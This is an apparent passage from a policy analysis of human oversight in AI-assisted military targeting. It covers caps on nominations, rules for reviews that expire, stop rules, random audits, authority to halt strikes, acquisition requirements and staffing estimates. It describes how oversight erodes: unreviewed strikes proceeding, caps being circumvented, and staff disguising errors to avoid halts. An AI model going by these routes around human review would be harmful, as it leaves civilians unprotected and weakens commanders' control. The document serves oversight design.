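Here R is the number of reviewers, u is the share of their time that the commander is willing to fill, and m is the minimum time in minutes for a proper review. With 20 reviewers, 80 per cent of their time filled and five minutes per case, the limit is 192 cases an hour. Air traffic managers similarly hold aircraft on the ground when the airspace ahead is full.

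The cap protects review time directly and makes the trade-off with volume visible. A commander who wants 400 nominations an hour has to find more reviewers or sign an order shortening the five-minute review. However, some real targets will wait or escape. Missile defence cannot use a cap, because the attacker decides how many missiles arrive.

Staff under pressure can get round a cap by treating a whole compound as one nomination, so the cap should count every building or vehicle that could have been misidentified. The software must also select which 192 cases to put forward. If it selects those with the highest confidence scores, reviewers may see mostly easy targets while launchers remain in the queue. It is unclear whether any force has a formal cap of this kind.

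### When time runs out

Even with a cap, some reviews will not finish in time. In the earlier queueing example, a reviewer at 90 per cent load missed the ten-minute deadline in about 20 cases an hour. The software needs a rule for what happens to a case when its review misses the deadline.

| Rule | What happens | Main danger | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | The case waits, and staff recheck it before any strike | A growing backlog of old cases | Warehouses and other fixed sites |
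| Drop | The case closes, and staff need new evidence to reopen it | A real target escapes | Launchers and other moving targets |
| Proceed | The strike goes ahead without a finished review | Nobody notices a mistake | Incoming missiles |

Under the third rule, the busiest reviewers let through the most unreviewed strikes. A sudden rush of target nominations would therefore weaken human control just when mistakes are hardest to notice. Patriot's automatic mode works roughly this way, which is defensible against incoming missiles but would be very hard to justify for a strike on a warehouse.

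Dropping a case is safer, but a program that still detects the same truck may nominate it again a minute later, and a tired reviewer who has seen it five times may take the repetition as confirmation. The software should label repeat nominations and show which evidence is new. Holding a case also requires an alarm, because people can forget a case if nothing makes them return to it.

### When to stop

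Some mistakes reveal a fault that affects more than one case. Hudson proposes that Congress adopt a "civilian stop rule", under which credible evidence of grave civilian harm would suspend the use of that AI system in comparable missions, start an independent review of the data and the approval process, and require a public explanation. He compares this to an "error budget" in software engineering, under which a company stops releasing new features once its service has failed more than an agreed amount. He notes that the Red Cross has recommended retesting or suspending military AI systems when doubts arise about their reliability, safety or legality.

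A stop rule would not have saved the school in Minab, but it might have prevented similar strikes over the following weeks, because American forces still had more than nine-tenths of the campaign's targets left to strike. But by Hudson's account, Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes, so suspending it in every comparable mission would have halted much of the campaign. That would have given commanders a strong motive to judge the evidence not credible. An enemy could also invent reports of civilian deaths to trigger a pause.

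A narrower halt would be easier to use. After Minab, Central Command could have suspended strikes on fixed sites whose data were more than a year old and kept attacking launchers. Someone outside the operations staff would have to judge whether a report was credible, since the people running the campaign have the most to lose from a pause.

Random checks can trigger a halt before a disaster becomes public. Suppose a team checks 150 cases a day, the commander accepts an error rate of 1 per cent, and operations stop if the team finds five or more errors in a day. At the accepted error rate, this rule causes a false alarm about once every eight weeks. If a fault raises the rate to 5 per cent, there is an 87 per cent chance of a halt on the first day. The team should also look for common causes, because even two errors from the same outdated map may justify suspending every case that used it.

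The House draft contains no automatic halt and states that the Pentagon need not suspend ongoing operations while it updates its policy. But it would require reports twice a year on which systems officials had approved, restricted or suspended, so Congress would learn whether officials had used their power to suspend a system.

### Who can slow a headquarters down

These designs depend on people who can refuse a commander who wants to move quickly. The data and evaluation teams that CSET recommends could monitor the system while approvers review individual cases, but their main purpose would be to help commands develop and deploy software faster. A team whose success depends on deploying a system is badly placed to halt it, so the chief evaluator should report to the commander or deputy commander rather than to the head of operations or the software's developers.

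Stopping more cases at once could require more authority. Anyone on the staff could hold a single case, as workers in many car factories can stop the production line. The evaluator could suspend every case that shares a suspected fault. Only the commander could restart them, after recording a reason. Under this rule, the intelligence officer who doubted the embassy target in 1999 could have held it instead of telephoning colleagues who misunderstood him. But if holds are too easy to place, one anxious officer could block dozens of sound strikes, so each hold should go to a second person within a fixed time.

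Allies can provide another check in multinational operations, where a "red card" lets a country's representative refuse to take part in a strike that breaks that country's rules. Oktenli points out that the representative needs enough time to see the target, the intelligence and the legal basis, and that NATO's standards do not explain how this would work when software has cut the process to seconds. Allies could use their red cards earlier by refusing whole categories of target, but, as with any other advance authorisation, conditions may change after the decision.

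Legal advisers' time is also limited. If a lawyer spent three minutes on each of 1,000 nominations an hour, the headquarters would need 50 lawyers working without a break. Advising only on the 50 high-risk cases would take two and a half lawyers. Lawyers can affect many more cases by helping to set the cut-offs, sorting rules and expiry times before operations begin. Additional Protocol I requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders "at the appropriate level", which leaves room for advice on individual cases or on the rules. A lawyer who works only on the rules may never see how staff apply them, so some should also read a few randomly chosen low-risk files each day.

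Jesse Crifasi, who now advises the defence industry, argues in a piece for the Modern War Institute that doctrine should fix the points at which a human decision is required, not just preferred. He doesn't list those points. The sensible candidates are approving a category, deciding any case that exceeds its limits, rechecking a fixed site for the last time and restarting after a halt. Writing them into doctrine would make them harder to skip during busy periods, though commanders would need a way to change a rule that worked badly.

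### Asking for oversight when buying the software

Many of these designs need supporting software. Maven or its successor would have to time approvals, block planted targets, count open cases and suspend everything that used a particular map. Requesting such features before engineers build the system is much cheaper than adding them during a war.

Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, examined whether American rules prompt officials to ask about five concerns. They invented a program that combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator, and followed it through the planning phase of the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main process for buying software. They compared it with an ordinary flight-planning program and judged whether the guidance on each concern was explicit, partial or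 absent.

Only the guidance on testing was explicit. Human oversight was one of the four areas with partial coverage. The Pentagon has published general principles on responsibility and human supervision, but the pathway has no dedicated document for human oversight and no review gate where officials must confirm, before development begins, that the oversight will work. A program office can still plan for it if someone there knows what to ask for. The ordinary guidance was generally enough for the flight planner, because its operators only had to check a route against known facts about fuel, weight and weather.

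The study also found no clear rule for when a drop in performance should lead to retraining or a new approval, and no firm requirement to record which data and model version went into each release. Without that record, an evaluator who finds a bad set of training images may not know which headquarters are using the model trained on them.

One analyst made these judgments about an invented program, and they cover only the planning phase. Real program offices may do better than the written rules require. But others can easily check whether a document or gate is missing, and a simple fix would be to require an oversight plan that states the expected number of nominations, the number of reviewers and the minimum time for each case.

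Congress may require some of the missing features. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate committee's draft would require a way to return a system to manual control, as well as the power to intervene in or stop it. The draft would also rely on the Pentagon's independent testing office to ensure that systems work in realistic conditions, although this year's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The negotiated text that the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released on 8 December may differ from these committee drafts.

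### Which designs work together

Sorting works well with planted targets, which show how many errors the 15-second reviews miss. Random checks provide evidence for deciding when to halt strikes. Capping nominations means fewer reviews expire, and dropping expired cases keeps them from filling the queue. Advance approval works for launchers in an empty valley if staff recheck each launcher shortly before the strike.

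In other combinations, the measures undermine each other. Second opinions take time, so without more staff they cause more reviews to expire. If strikes proceed when a review expires, adding a reviewer could increase the number of strikes that nobody has finished checking. Halts can discourage honest reporting, because an officer who knows that one more error will stop the campaign may describe that error as something else. That is a reason to base halts on a separate team's checks rather than the staff's own reports. Commanders may also be tempted to combine sorting with advance approval by letting low-risk cases through without review, which would leave civilians in a wrongly sorted case with no protection.

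The compatible designs need more people than sorting alone. For 1,000 nominations an hour, the work might look like this:

| Task | Person-minutes per hour |
|---|---|
| Sorted review | 1,175 |
| Ten planted targets | 12 |
| Separate second review of the 50 high-risk cases | 500 |
| Three minutes of legal advice on each of those 50 | 150 |
| 150 random checks a day, at an hour each | 375 |
| Total | 2,212 |

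At 80 per cent load, that is about 46 people at any moment, or 138 across three eight-hour shifts. That total would be nearly seven times the 20 people in the Maven exercises, but about a fourteenth of the 2,000-person targeting cell of 2003.
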